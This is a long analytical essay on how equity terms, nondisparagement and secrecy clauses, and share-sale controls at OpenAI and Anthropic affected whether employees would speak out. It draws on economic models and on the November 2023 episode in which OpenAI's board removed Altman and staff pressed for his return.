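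Donating equity raised a similar problem. OpenAI had sometimes let current employees donate vested units to charity, which can bring a tax benefit, but according to internal messages these rounds were likely to be for "active employees only". Barnes wrote that OpenAI had not let her donate her units, put them in a charitable fund or give them to another employee, so in 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any eventual proceeds. The June 2024 document did not resolve this. FeedBagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* says that OpenAI's equity team has since opened donations to current and former employees with eligible shares, but this is weak evidence because it is an aggregator's summary of someone else's reporting.

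### Buying people out

OpenAI's right to buy back units at "fair market value" alarmed many former staff, because they had reported that value to the US tax authority as $0 each time they received a grant. Several asked whether the company could take their units for nothing. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

The fear that OpenAI would repurchase units for nothing was probably exaggerated. A unit that shares only in a company's future growth is commonly treated for tax purposes as worth nothing on the day of the grant, because its holder would receive nothing if the company closed that day. But that doesn't determine the unit's price three years later, and OpenAI would have struggled to defend a valuation of zero for units that investors had just bought for large sums. The more realistic danger was a repurchase at a fair price shortly before a large rise in value,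 as in Ruth's case.

OpenAI addressed both dangers in the June document by writing that it "will not enforce any provision" that forces redemption at fair market value, and that it would revise its equity documents accordingly. It also promised to change the nondisparagement clause in its exit papers. But on cancellation and control over sale, as far as the reports show, it promised only to refrain from using a right or to follow a new policy.

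### Anthropic's severance agreements

In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign nondisparagement agreements and to keep the agreements secret. He wrote that it had offered at least one of them a significant financial incentive to do so. Some readers had assumed that Anthropic would have nothing like OpenAI's exit terms, because its founders had left OpenAI partly to build AI more safely. Habryka knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

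McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in July that the company had never tied nondisparagement to vested equity. It had, however, put standard nondisparagement terms into its severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic now thought that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He wrote that anyone who had signed the terms was free to disclose that fact, and that the company regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". The company would not enforce the terms against signers who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic.

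A second argument began over the word "unclear." Habryka replied that the agreements he knew of had been perfectly clear in prohibiting any mention of the nondisparagement clause. Nanda, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, settled the point in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* by publishing the wording he had signed, which required both sides to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was claiming only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed a confidential nondisparagement agreement, not that it had never offered one.

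Nanda's agreement was much gentler than OpenAI's in other ways. Anthropic paid him cash for signing, and he had no equity it could threaten to take. Each side promised not to make disparaging or untrue remarks about the other. The agreement, written under British law, exempted legally protected whistleblowing and reports of crimes or regulatory breaches. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement to him and negotiate changes, whereas OpenAI had told at least one person who asked for more time that it needed a signature within seven days.

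He still had regrets, writing that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing the money and walking away. Once free to criticise Anthropic, he had little to add. He was broadly a fan, and his main worry was that the company pushed AI capabilities forward and made the race between developers worse. He does not seem to have been keeping quiet about a scandal, but outsiders could not have known that while the promise was in force.

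Anthropic's general promise covered concerns about safety but was not a full release. A former employee asked whether the company would still enforce the nondisparagement clause against other criticism, such as a complaint about how it treated its staff. In a second statement, McCandlish did not answer that question but invited anyone with concerns to email human resources. Nanda did so and obtained a release from both the nondisparagement clause and the secrecy clause. His agreement was mutual, and OpenAI had excluded mutual agreements from its own release. Anthropic's release of Nanda makes it harder to argue that a mutual promise must stay in place because both sides made it.

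The number of people who signed such agreements at Anthropic is unknown. Companies mostly offer severance pay to people they dismiss or lay off, and one employee who left in June 2023 said that Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement. A start-up founder who joined the discussion said that both severance templates he had received, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm, contained nondisparagement and secrecy clauses. He said companies include these clauses because they fear public complaints from people they have dismissed, which they cannot easily answer without legal risk.

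That defence works better for Anthropic than it would have for OpenAI, because a person who refuses ordinary severance gives up some weeks or months of extra pay but keeps everything they had already earned. The defence does not justify the secrecy clause, since Anthropic could have kept the amount confidential while letting people say that they had signed. Anthropic's timing is also open to criticism. It began removing the terms nine days after OpenAI's memo and acknowledged them publicly only after Habryka's accusation.

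### A policy on raising concerns

OpenAI also wrote rules for staff who want to report a problem while they still work there. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), published that October, the company told staff they had a responsibility to speak up about suspected misconduct or any violation of law or company policy. In January 2026 it replaced this with a longer version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in which it promises to protect people from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith and expects managers to pass those concerns on promptly. OpenAI (2026) announced that the policy covers AI safety issues as well as breaches of law and company rules.

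AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, had assessed the 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy with outside experts and sent OpenAI its findings. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. The group knows the subject well, though it was partly judging a response to its own advice. The Information reported that OpenAI was following similar steps by Anthropic, and that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

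Under the policy, an employee who suspects that a safety test was skipped can report it, with the company's written promise that she will not suffer for it. The exit papers created a different problem. A former employee who wants to tell a newspaper that OpenAI is reckless needs freedom from a nondisparagement agreement and a secure right to sell her shares, and the policy provides neither.

### Pay and sales at OpenAI since 2025

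OpenAI's switch to ordinary stock and restricted stock units removed the profit cap and the unusual instrument that had made the original threat hard to understand. The shares still had no public market, so staff continued to depend on company-run sales.

Those sales became much larger. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank had bought $1 billion of employee shares at a valuation of $300 billion, while OpenAI was already discussing another sale at $500 billion. The second became the $6.6 billion sale of October 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* says that OpenAI tripled the limit per person because investors asked it to. Investors therefore seem to have wanted more stock than staff could offer under the old limit. In a sale like that, the priority for current employees would have reduced the amount former employees could sell by little or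 nothing.

The 75 or so people who reached the new $30 million limit sold about $2.25 billion in total. The other sellers, more than 500 people, sold about $4.35 billion, averaging roughly $8 million each. If OpenAI kept its promise of equal limits, a former employee could sell fifteen times as much in that sale as in a round with a $2 million limit. A sale of that size would have removed most of the company's leverage over many of the people the 2024 threats had frightened.

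Sellers must have held their shares for at least two years. According to The Decoder, many were cashing out for the first time since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. A holding period ties pay to staying less strongly than a low limit on sales by former staff, because the time counts whether or not the person stays. But someone who leaves soon after a large grant vests may wait a long time for any money, and during that wait she still needs to be on OpenAI's list of sellers.

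Unvested equity is now the main thing an employee loses by leaving. OpenAI reduced that loss for new employees when it dropped the one-year cliff. Walker attributes the change to competition for engineers and thinks other start-ups are unlikely to copy it. Had Ruth's 4,800 units vested evenly each month from her first day, she would have left in month eleven with 1,100 of them instead of none. Later in her career, unvested equity would give her as much reason to stay as before, and perhaps more, because the stock awards are so large. An employee with $3 million still to vest has a good reason to stay regardless of any exit document.

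### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic's staff no longer have to wait for the company to organise a share sale. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results. After that, most of them must use a trading plan, in which they commit in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees.

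Under such restrictions, called a lock-up, insiders agree that for a set period after a listing they will not sell their shares, or will sell only in stages, so that a flood of shares does not push down the price. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reported from the prospectus, the document that describes the offering to investors, that the first stage would cover both current and former employees, as well as consultants, officers and directors who are not founders. Terms are stricter for the seven founders, who cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News.

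A hypothetical employee with 10,000 vested shares could sell 1,000 of them on the first day, for about $97,000 at that day's closing price. Her other 9,000 were then worth about $875,000. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that the price had fallen to $88.30 by the next evening, which reduced their value to about $795,000. She can sell 3,500 more after the first results, and the last 5,500 will normally go through a trading plan. The delay can cost her a lot of money if the price keeps falling.

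A prospectus sets the stages of the delay in advance for whole classes of holders, so the delay does not depend on what Anthropic thinks of a particular former employee. OpenAI's 2023 agreement, by contrast, let a manager choose the sellers one by one. Once the restrictions end, a former employee who has publicly attacked the company can sell to any buyer on the exchange, at the same price as the chief executive.

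OpenAI is not yet publicly listed. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in June that the company had filed papers with the US securities regulator. At a conference that autumn, its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready for a listing in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The company was also raising about $30 billion privately, partly in case the listing was delayed. Until it lists, former employees who want to sell their equity have to rely on its June 2024 policy document, which OpenAI wrote on its own and could rewrite in the same way.

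## How a threat to earned equity buys silence

Because OpenAI could change its policy again, a former employee who wants to criticise the company still has to guess how it would react. A threat to her equity can therefore keep her quiet even if nobody at OpenAI intends to carry it out and no court would uphold it.

### Staying, silence and support

An employer can use a loyalty instrument to encourage employees to stay, keep quiet or actively support it, but these don't always go together. A researcher may stay for ten years while complaining often about the company, or leave for a competitor and never criticize her old employer.

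Vesting mainly gives employees a reason to stay. When Ruth, the hypothetical employee, resigned in month 36, she forfeited 1,200 unvested units, worth $360,000 at the last price, whether she later praised OpenAI or attacked it. The exit papers gave her a reason to stay silent, because OpenAI made her 2,600 vested units, worth $780,000, depend on her signature. It asked for that signature only once she was leaving, when the demand could do little to keep her.

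The division isn't perfect, because a current employee may keep quiet for fear of being fired and losing her unvested equity. But that fear ends when she leaves, so a company that wants silence from former staff needs a threat that still applies to them.

Active support is harder to buy than silence, because a company can see whether someone has resigned and can read what she publishes, but it can't easily tell whether her support is sincere. OpenAI's nondisparagement clause did not require anyone to praise the company.

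### When it pays to sign

Suppose a departing employee thinks there is a chance p that she will lose equity worth E if she refuses to sign, and she values her freedom to speak at b dollars. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that a 10% chance of losing $100 seems as bad to her as losing $10 for certain, she signs when pE is greater than b.

Suppose, for illustration, that an employee has $2 million in earned equity and a 10% chance of losing it if she refuses to sign. Her expected loss from refusing is $200,000, so she signs unless she values her freedom to speak at more than that.

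Few people are risk-neutral about most of their savings. Economists often describe a more cautious person with logarithmic utility, on which falling from $2 million to $1 million hurts as much as falling from $1 million to $500,000. Suppose the $2 million of equity is 85% of her total wealth, W, the share that Daniel Kokotajlo estimated for his own family when he refused to sign. Her total is then about $2.35 million, and losing the equity would leave her with $353,000. Her expected utility from taking the risk is

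0.9 ln(W) + 0.1 ln(0.15W) = ln(0.15^0.1 × W) ≈ ln(0.827W).

She would therefore give up about 17% of her wealth, roughly $407,000, to avoid the risk, which is twice as much as a risk-neutral person would.

| Chance of losing $2 million in equity | Worth paying to avoid it, if risk-neutral | If cautious, with equity 85% of wealth | If cautious, with equity 10% of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $44,000 | $21,000 |
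| 10% | $200,000 | $407,000 | $210,000 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,442,000 | $1,026,000 |

The same threat puts much more pressure on a researcher whose savings are nearly all in one company than on an executive with $18 million elsewhere. It also weakens as people sell their shares. Someone who sold most of her stake in OpenAI's October 2025 sale has less equity at risk and more cash to live on if the company takes the rest.

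b is hard to judge when she signs, because she has to put a dollar value on her freedom to say things she may not yet know or believe. Suppose she sees a 20% chance that she will one day have something to say that would be worth $500,000 to her. Then b is $100,000, which is less than $200,000, so she signs if she is risk-neutral.

Two years later, the unlikely case arises. Her written promise to keep quiet now gives the company clearer legal grounds for taking her equity. If that raises p to 30%, speaking would cost her $600,000 on average. Signing was reasonable at the time, but it now keeps her silent in the one case where she badly wants to speak. Neel Nanda regretted his agreement with Anthropic because he felt he had undervalued his freedom to speak, which suggests that people may also set b too low.

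Many of the people who signed probably never made a calculation like this. Someone may assume the papers are normal if she has a week to decide, no lawyer, and a company representative telling her that the terms apply to everyone. So the rule explains why a careful person might have signed, but we can't use it to infer how many people signed for that reason.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

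In the rule, p is the employee's estimate of how likely the company is to carry out its threat, and she has to make it before the company acts. If every departing employee puts p at 10% and values her freedom to speak at less than $200,000, they all sign. OpenAI can then truthfully say that it never took back anyone's vested equity, whether or not the threat was a bluff.

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, built a well-known model of employment on the same logic. Employers can't watch their workers all the time, so they pay high wages and fire anyone they catch shirking. A worker makes an effort if

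q(V_E − V_U) ≥ e,

where q is the rate at which the firm catches shirkers, V_E is the value to her of having the job, V_U is the value of being unemployed, and e is the effort she could save by shirking. The condition has the same form as pE > b. When it holds, nobody shirks, so the firm never fires anyone for shirking. An employer in this model could truthfully claim that it had never dismissed a lazy worker, although the fear of dismissal was the only thing keeping its staff at work.

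Reporters have described two people who defied OpenAI's threat, Kokotajlo and the unnamed man with a lawyer, but their cases are weak evidence of whether the threat was real. Even if the company had been inclined to cancel the equity of half the people who refused, there was a one-in-four chance that both men would keep theirs. Kokotajlo's case is even weaker evidence, since OpenAI probably dropped the threat before his 60 days ran out.

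The real chance of cancellation was probably low, because a person who had lost her equity would have little left to lose by talking, and her former colleagues would have started to worry about their own stakes. But the cautious employee in the table would pay $44,000 to avoid even a 1% chance of cancellation, and many people would not pay that much for the right to criticise a former employer.

Shapiro and Stiglitz's model also shows why an AI company might want more than the power to dismiss. If a worker can immediately get an equally good job, V_U equals V_E and the worker has no reason to fear dismissal. Skilled AI researchers are close to that position. Workers who expect to leave soon also fear dismissal less, since, as Shapiro and Stiglitz put it, "one might as well cheat on the firm". A threat to equity that a worker has already earned has neither weakness, because a new employer's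 salary doesn't restore that equity.

### A private cost and a shared benefit

Suppose a former employee knows that her company skipped an important safety test, and that this information would be worth $10 to each of a million people. Publishing it would create $10 million of benefit at an expected cost of $200,000, but she would bear the whole cost and receive $10 of the benefit.

Her own b therefore has to cover the difference, whether it comes from conscience, anger or the hope of a career in AI policy. Caring about strangers helps but isn't always enough. If she values each dollar they gain at one cent, publishing is worth about $100,000 to her, and she still keeps quiet. A donor who offered to replace her equity could change her decision.

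If ten people know about the skipped test, each would rather one of the others spoke. Speaking together would lower the risk for each, because a company would look much worse punishing ten critics at once than punishing one. OpenAI's secrecy clause made this difficult to arrange, since it did not allow signers to discuss the terms with former colleagues. The group criticism that Kokotajlo joined came in June 2024, after Vox had published the terms and OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their nondisparagement obligations.

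### What outsiders can infer from silence

If people can speak freely, their silence is mild evidence that they have nothing bad to report. A secret nondisparagement agreement removes most of that evidence, and outsiders can't tell because they don't know the agreement exists.

Take an outsider who starts out thinking it equally likely that a company's departing staff are content or seriously worried. Suppose that if they are worried, there is a 60% chance that at least one of them will criticise the company in public within a year, and that if they are content, the chance is 10%. A year passes and nobody speaks. The probability of that silence was 90% if they were content and 40% if they were worried, so by Bayes' rule the probability that they are content rises from 50% to

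0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69%.

Now suppose that everyone who leaves has signed a promise not to criticise the company. The chance of public criticism falls to 4% if they are worried and 1% if they are content. The same quiet year now raises the probability that they are content only to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.96) ≈ 51%.

The outsider can learn almost nothing from the silence. But if the nondisparagement promise is secret, she doesn't know to use the second calculation. She keeps her estimate at 69%, and the company gets credit for satisfied staff it may not have. When she learns of the promise, she has to revise her view of every quiet year in which it applied.

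Secret agreements at one company also harm other companies. Suppose our outsider learns that half of all AI companies use such agreements but can't find out which. With the same figures, a quiet year at any one company would justify only about 58% confidence that its staff are content. A company that lets people speak freely therefore gets much less credit when they don't criticize it. It can regain that credit by publishing its exit terms and letting former staff confirm them.

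These calculations assume that worried and satisfied staff are equally likely to face such agreements. If companies with more to hide use them more often, discovering a secret agreement is itself a bad sign, but a weak one, because the clauses also appear in the ordinary severance templates that start-ups get from their lawyers.

### Deferred pay

*Severance Pay, Pensions, and Efficient Mobility* (Lazear, 1982) describes firms that hold back part of workers' pay, giving them less than they produce early in their careers and more later. A worker who shirks risks missing the well-paid years, so she works hard now. The economist Kevin Lang compares the arrangement to a bond. The worker's low early wages are in effect a deposit, which she gets back through higher wages later but forfeits if the firm catches her shirking.

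Suppose a worker produces $500,000 a year for four years, and her firm pays her $300,000 in each of the first two years and $700,000 in each of the last two. Ignoring interest, her total pay equals what she produces, but after two years the firm owes her $400,000. A competitor then offers her $600,000 a year. Over the next two years she would earn $1.2 million by moving and $1.4 million by staying, so she stays, even though she would produce more at the competitor.

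Lazear's solution is severance pay equal to what the firm owes the employee. If she gets $400,000 on leaving, moving brings her $1.6 million and she takes the better job. If the competitor had offered only $450,000 a year, moving would have brought her $1.3 million, and she would have been right to stay.

Vested equity can serve the same purpose as that severance pay, since the employee keeps it when she leaves. On this theory, unvested equity should give people a reason to stay and work hard, while vested equity should leave them free to move to an employer who can make better use of them. Before June 2024, OpenAI weakened that freedom by making people who joined competitors sell their equity outside the main tender offer. But anyone who signed the promise of silence could still leave and work where she liked.

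Lazear also pointed out that vesting in a pension means little if the employer can change the benefit formula. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem, because their vested units still depended on a release that the company had to find acceptable and on sales that it controlled.

*Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* uses the term "trust fund" for what a worker would lose if the firm dismissed her for shirking. It shows that gradually rising pay is not a perfect substitute for a deposit paid at the start. One difference is that a new worker has built up almost nothing to lose. A threat to vested equity would have the same weakness against new employees. Under the 2023 agreement, someone who left OpenAI in month eleven had no vested units, so the threat gave her no reason to sign. It would have been strongest against people who had stayed for years, who were also likely to know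 the most.

The evidence for deferred pay as a motive is mixed. Lazear examined 244 of the largest American pension plans, covering about 8 million workers, and found that pensions were commonly worth more in total to people who retired early. He took this as a sign that employers were buying out older workers whose wages exceeded what they produced. *A test of Lazear's mandatory retirement model* (Stern and Todd, 2000) examined the related idea that firms impose a retirement age because they pay older workers more than they produce. Firms with pension programmes tended to have mandatory retirement, as the theory suggests, but estimates from the paper's retirement model were inconsistent with an important prediction about who retires early. Both studies concern older workers in long careers, so they are only a rough guide to researchers who may change companies every few years.

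### Holding a deposit, and changing the deal

An employer could avoid the delay by asking each worker for a cash deposit on the first day. Shapiro and Stiglitz argue that this may not work because many workers couldn't afford the deposit, and the firm would be tempted to keep it by falsely accusing a good worker of shirking. Outsiders can't easily check how hard she worked. The firm's reputation offers some protection, but job applicants often don't know how it treated past workers.

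Vested units that a company can cancel are much like such a deposit. Under its 2023 agreement, OpenAI decided for itself whether a member's presence was "materially adverse" to it. The secrecy clause kept applicants from learning how OpenAI treated people who left, which weakened the protection that OpenAI's reputation might have given them.

The deposit comparison leaves out a change in the terms. In Lazear's account, the worker knows from the start what she must do to get her money back, but OpenAI's staff were first asked to promise silence as they left, after they had done the work.

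*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) analyses this kind of problem, which economists call hold-up. In its example, a printer installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The next-best customer would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and offer little more than $3,500. The printer accepts because the offer covers the $1,500 daily cost of running the press and no one else would pay more. The publisher thus captures nearly $2,000 a day that the printer was counting on when he bought the press. Without the other customer, the publisher could push the price down to about $2,500, below which the printer would do better to move the press elsewhere.

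Ruth is like a printer with only one customer. She has already worked for three years, and she can't sell her units to anyone else without OpenAI's consent. The company can therefore demand something new in return for what she has earned, and she may agree to anything she would mind less than losing the units.

Klein and colleagues count a broken agreement as opportunism only if the other side did not expect the breach. By that standard, OpenAI's request for a release of legal claims was not opportunism. Its request for a promise of silence was much closer to opportunism, unless the 2023 agreement already entitled OpenAI to ask for one.

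An unlawful threat can work because its target may lose too much while waiting for a legal remedy. If a printer threatens to pull out his press in breach of contract, the newspaper's publisher could go to court, but he may give in because he would lose money every day the paper failed to appear. Similarly, a former employee whose units OpenAI had cancelled could have won them back in arbitration and still have missed a tender offer while she waited.

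People who expect hold-up try to avoid depending on one partner. At an AI company, they might ask for more salary and less equity, have a lawyer read the equity agreement before they join, or sell as much as they can in every tender offer, as Zvi Mowshowitz advised OpenAI's former staff. If enough applicants did this, the company would have to pay more to hire them. OpenAI kept its clause for about five years while few people knew of it, and gave up the threat within six days of Piper's first report. This is consistent with the idea that the company's reputation with present and future staff could restrain it only after they knew what it was doing.

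### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman divided responses to a failing organisation into exit (leaving) and voice (complaining in the hope of improving it). Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. In a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled treating exit as generally free of cost unless loyalty was present, and voice as costly because it takes time, effort and perhaps money. He thought he had underrated voice, partly because its cost can sometimes turn into a benefit. A former employee, for example, may find speaking out satisfying.

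Leaving is expensive for someone with millions of dollars of unvested equity. Hirschman's framework suggests that if a company makes leaving expensive but lets employees complain safely, more of the unhappy ones will stay and complain. Their complaints may be useful to the company's leaders.

People can normally criticize an employer more safely after resigning, because they no longer have a manager who can punish them. OpenAI's exit papers reduced that safety by putting departing employees' earned equity at risk if they criticized the company. Vesting had already made leaving expensive, so an unhappy employee who complained stood to lose something whether she stayed or left. The public would probably hear less about problems at the company as a result, and so would its board, which may learn of them from the press or former staff.

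### A share in success or a benefit that leaders can revoke

Employee equity gives staff a reason to want the company to succeed. If the company's leaders can cancel or freeze that equity after granting it, staff also have a reason to please those leaders.

The threat of losing equity gives an employee a much larger financial reason to stay silent than the damage her criticism might do to the value of her shares. An employee with $2 million of equity in a company worth $852 billion, OpenAI's valuation in its 2026 share sale, owns about one part in 426,000. If she publishes a criticism that reduces the company's value by $1 billion, her stake falls by about $2,350. If the criticism also carries a 10% chance that the company cancels her equity, her expected loss from cancellation is about $200,000, some 85 times as much.

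A shared stake can encourage criticism. An employee who owns equity and thinks the chief executive is damaging the company has a financial reason to want the board to replace him. But if her equity depends on his goodwill, she has more reason to protect him, or at least to keep quiet about the damage.

One can judge how revocable a stake is by asking what would happen to it if its holder attacked the company's leadership and the company still prospered. A former Anthropic employee whose lock-up has ended would gain along with every other shareholder, while a former OpenAI employee under the 2023 agreement might have gained nothing. A former OpenAI employee today is somewhere in between, because she still needs to be included in the company's next share sale.

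### The ordinary business case

Paying in equity makes sense for a start-up, which may be short of cash, wants people to stay long enough to finish difficult projects, and can attract talented staff with a share of a large future gain. Equity is a weaker incentive to work harder at a company of OpenAI's size. If the employee with $2 million of equity works all weekend and adds $10 million to the company's value, her stake rises by about $23. Large grants make more sense as a way to recruit and keep people.

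None of these purposes requires the power to cancel vested equity. The prospect of losing unvested equity already gives people a reason to stay, and vested equity ties their wealth to the company's success for as long as they hold it. One can argue for cancelling the equity of someone who has stolen from the company or sold its secrets, but that argument doesn't extend to someone who has only criticised it.

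Critics sometimes underrate the case for nondisparagement terms. A former employee speaks with an insider's authority, and the company may be unable to answer her without revealing private facts about her work. If her claims are false, a defamation case can take years. After a bitter dismissal, the company may prefer to pay to end the argument, and the employee may accept because she values the money more than the right to complain.

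That argument depends on the company paying. If it values a departing employee's silence at $300,000 and she values her freedom to speak at $100,000, any severance payment between those figures leaves both better off. If it values her silence at only $50,000, they make no deal and she remains free to speak. Because OpenAI offered people only the equity they had already earned, it never had to work out how much their silence was worth to it. Paying 500 former employees $200,000 each would have cost $100 million, while the threat cost almost nothing as long as people gave in.

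Even when a payment for silence is fair to the former employee, other people lose criticism they would have wanted to hear. That matters little if the criticism is about a rude manager at a small software firm, but more if the former employee knows how carefully a company tests systems that could harm people who never dealt with it. Anthropic recognised the difference in July 2024, when it promised not to enforce its old severance terms against signers who wanted to raise safety concerns.

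A company has a business reason to hide the amount it paid, since that stops the next person from asking for more, but this reason doesn't apply to hiding the nondisparagement promise itself. Hiding the promise mainly keeps outsiders from giving less weight to a former employee's silence. OpenAI has since given up the threat to earned equity and most of the old promises, and it has still grown and raised money at much higher valuations. One company's experience in a boom proves little, but it doesn't suggest that the business needed the threat or the promises.

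## Whether equity makes employees loyal to a leader

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He had his job back by the following Tuesday night, after nearly everyone at the company had threatened to leave. Staff were waiting at the time for a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and an obvious explanation is that they were protecting their money. If so, equity led them to support a leader openly, which is harder to achieve than keeping people quiet.

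### Five days in November

| Date in 2023 | Board and investors | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Board removes Altman | Greg Brockman, the president, and three senior researchers resign |
| Saturday 18 November | Doubts spread about the tender offer | Many staff publicly back Altman |
| Sunday 19 November | Board appoints Emmett Shear as interim chief executive | Dozens announce that they are resigning |
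| Monday 20 November | Microsoft hires Altman and Brockman and offers jobs to all staff | More than 500, then more than 700, sign a letter to the board |
| Tuesday 21 November | Altman's return agreed late at night | All but about 20 have signed |

OpenAI had about 770 employees. Fortune (2023) reported more than 700 signatures on Monday, and Today in the Markets reported that all but 20 employees had signed by Tuesday evening. The final figure usually given is 745, or 97%.

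The signers demanded that the board resign and reinstate Altman. They told the directors, "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. But they wrote only that they "may choose to" leave for Microsoft, so signing did not commit anyone to leaving. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the board was prepared to test their willingness to quit. Altman returned before it did, so nobody knows how many would have left.

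### The argument from money

The financial explanation has three premises:

1. Staff had a lot of money at stake in OpenAI.
2. They believed that Altman's removal would destroy much of it and that his return would save it.
3. This belief moved them to sign.

Many staff had a lot at stake. The Information reported that investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. An equal split of $1 billion among 770 people would have given each about $1.3 million, but holdings were far from equal, and anyone in their first year had no vested units to sell.

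People with nothing to sell must have signed in large numbers too. Suppose 300 of the 770 were in their first year. Even if all 25 people who didn't sign were among them, 275 of the 300, or 92%, would have signed. They could hope to sell their unvested units later, but only if they stayed at OpenAI.

There is good evidence that people expected Altman's removal to cost them money. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. On Monday, *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* (South China Morning Post) reported that some investors were considering writing their holdings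 down to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board. The tender offer resumed at the same $86 billion valuation after Altman returned.

Staff departures also threatened the value of employees' equity, since OpenAI would be worth very little without its researchers. An employee with $2 million of units who thinks that losing Altman would cut the company's value by 30% expects to lose $600,000 if her colleagues stay. If they leave, she may lose nearly all of the $2 million. Once she expects them to leave, her best hope is that the board reinstates Altman, even if she has no strong opinion of him.

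That explains why she would hope for his return, but not why she would sign. One signature among 745 makes little difference. If hers raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, it was worth at most $2,000 to her. Signing also had almost no downside for her, so a small motive may have been enough, but that motive could have been something other than money, such as not wanting to let down her coworkers.

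### The board's silence

The board's failure to explain Sam Altman's removal gave staff a reason to object that was unrelated to equity. They complained in their letter that the directors had provided no evidence for their allegations, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by PYMNTS. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, wrote that the board had not given its reasons even inside the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the removal, first gave her reasons publicly in May 2024, in an interview covered by Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board, which learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter.

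An employee with no shares could reasonably want to remove directors who had dismissed the chief executive without explanation and brought the company close to collapse within a weekend. The board's silence is a weaker explanation for the demand that Altman return, because Shear had promised to investigate how the removal came about, and an employee who only wanted the facts could have waited for that investigation.

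### Microsoft's offer

Fortune (2023) credits Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, with forcing the board to act by guaranteeing a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI. The guarantee made the staff's threat to leave believable, and signers didn't have to worry about losing their salaries. But it can't have first turned them against the board, because according to SemiAnalysis, most of them had publicly backed Altman on Saturday night, before Microsoft had offered them anything.

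Business Insider later spoke to current and former employees who said the threat had been a bluff. According to summaries of its story by Wccftech and Best of AI, most staff had no real interest in working for Microsoft. They thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic, and they would have missed out on the tender offer. Microsoft had agreed verbally to match their pay, but they doubted it would match their equity.

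This is the best evidence for the financial explanation. Anyone who wanted above all to work for Altman could have followed him to Microsoft, where he already had a job. If Business Insider's sources were typical, staff preferred that he return to OpenAI, the only place where their units would keep their value. But the sources may not have been typical, and someone who dislikes large companies would have had the same preference without owning equity.

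Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, also promised to match the cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned and joined the company. His offer could replace future grants, but it gave researchers no way to sell the OpenAI units they already held.

### Pressure from colleagues and trust in Altman

Some people told Business Insider they had felt pressure to sign the letter. Three senior executives, Mira Murati, Brad Lightcap and Jason Kwon, led the effort to bring Altman back, according to Today in the Markets. Business Insider reported that longtime employees with the most influence and the most money at stake had drafted the letter, while Shontell understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped. An employee who got the letter from her own managers had to consider how they would react if she refused to sign. Toner later said that many staff had feared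 retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

The pressure to sign would have grown as more people signed. When 500 had signed, 270 were still holding out, and by the end only about 25 were. The last 200 signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what people believed than the first 500. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed and apologised. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides.

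Trust in Altman best explains the resignations on the first day. Brockman and the researchers Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor left within hours, before Microsoft had offered them anything and before they could know that Altman would return. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* quotes Brockman as telling his wife, "We have to leave." Resigning put their equity at risk, and people trying to protect their shares would not have done it so quickly.

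For the other signers, trust in Altman is hard to separate from financial interest. An employee who thinks he is the best person to run OpenAI will also think her units are worth more with him in charge, and she may not know which of these beliefs made her sign.
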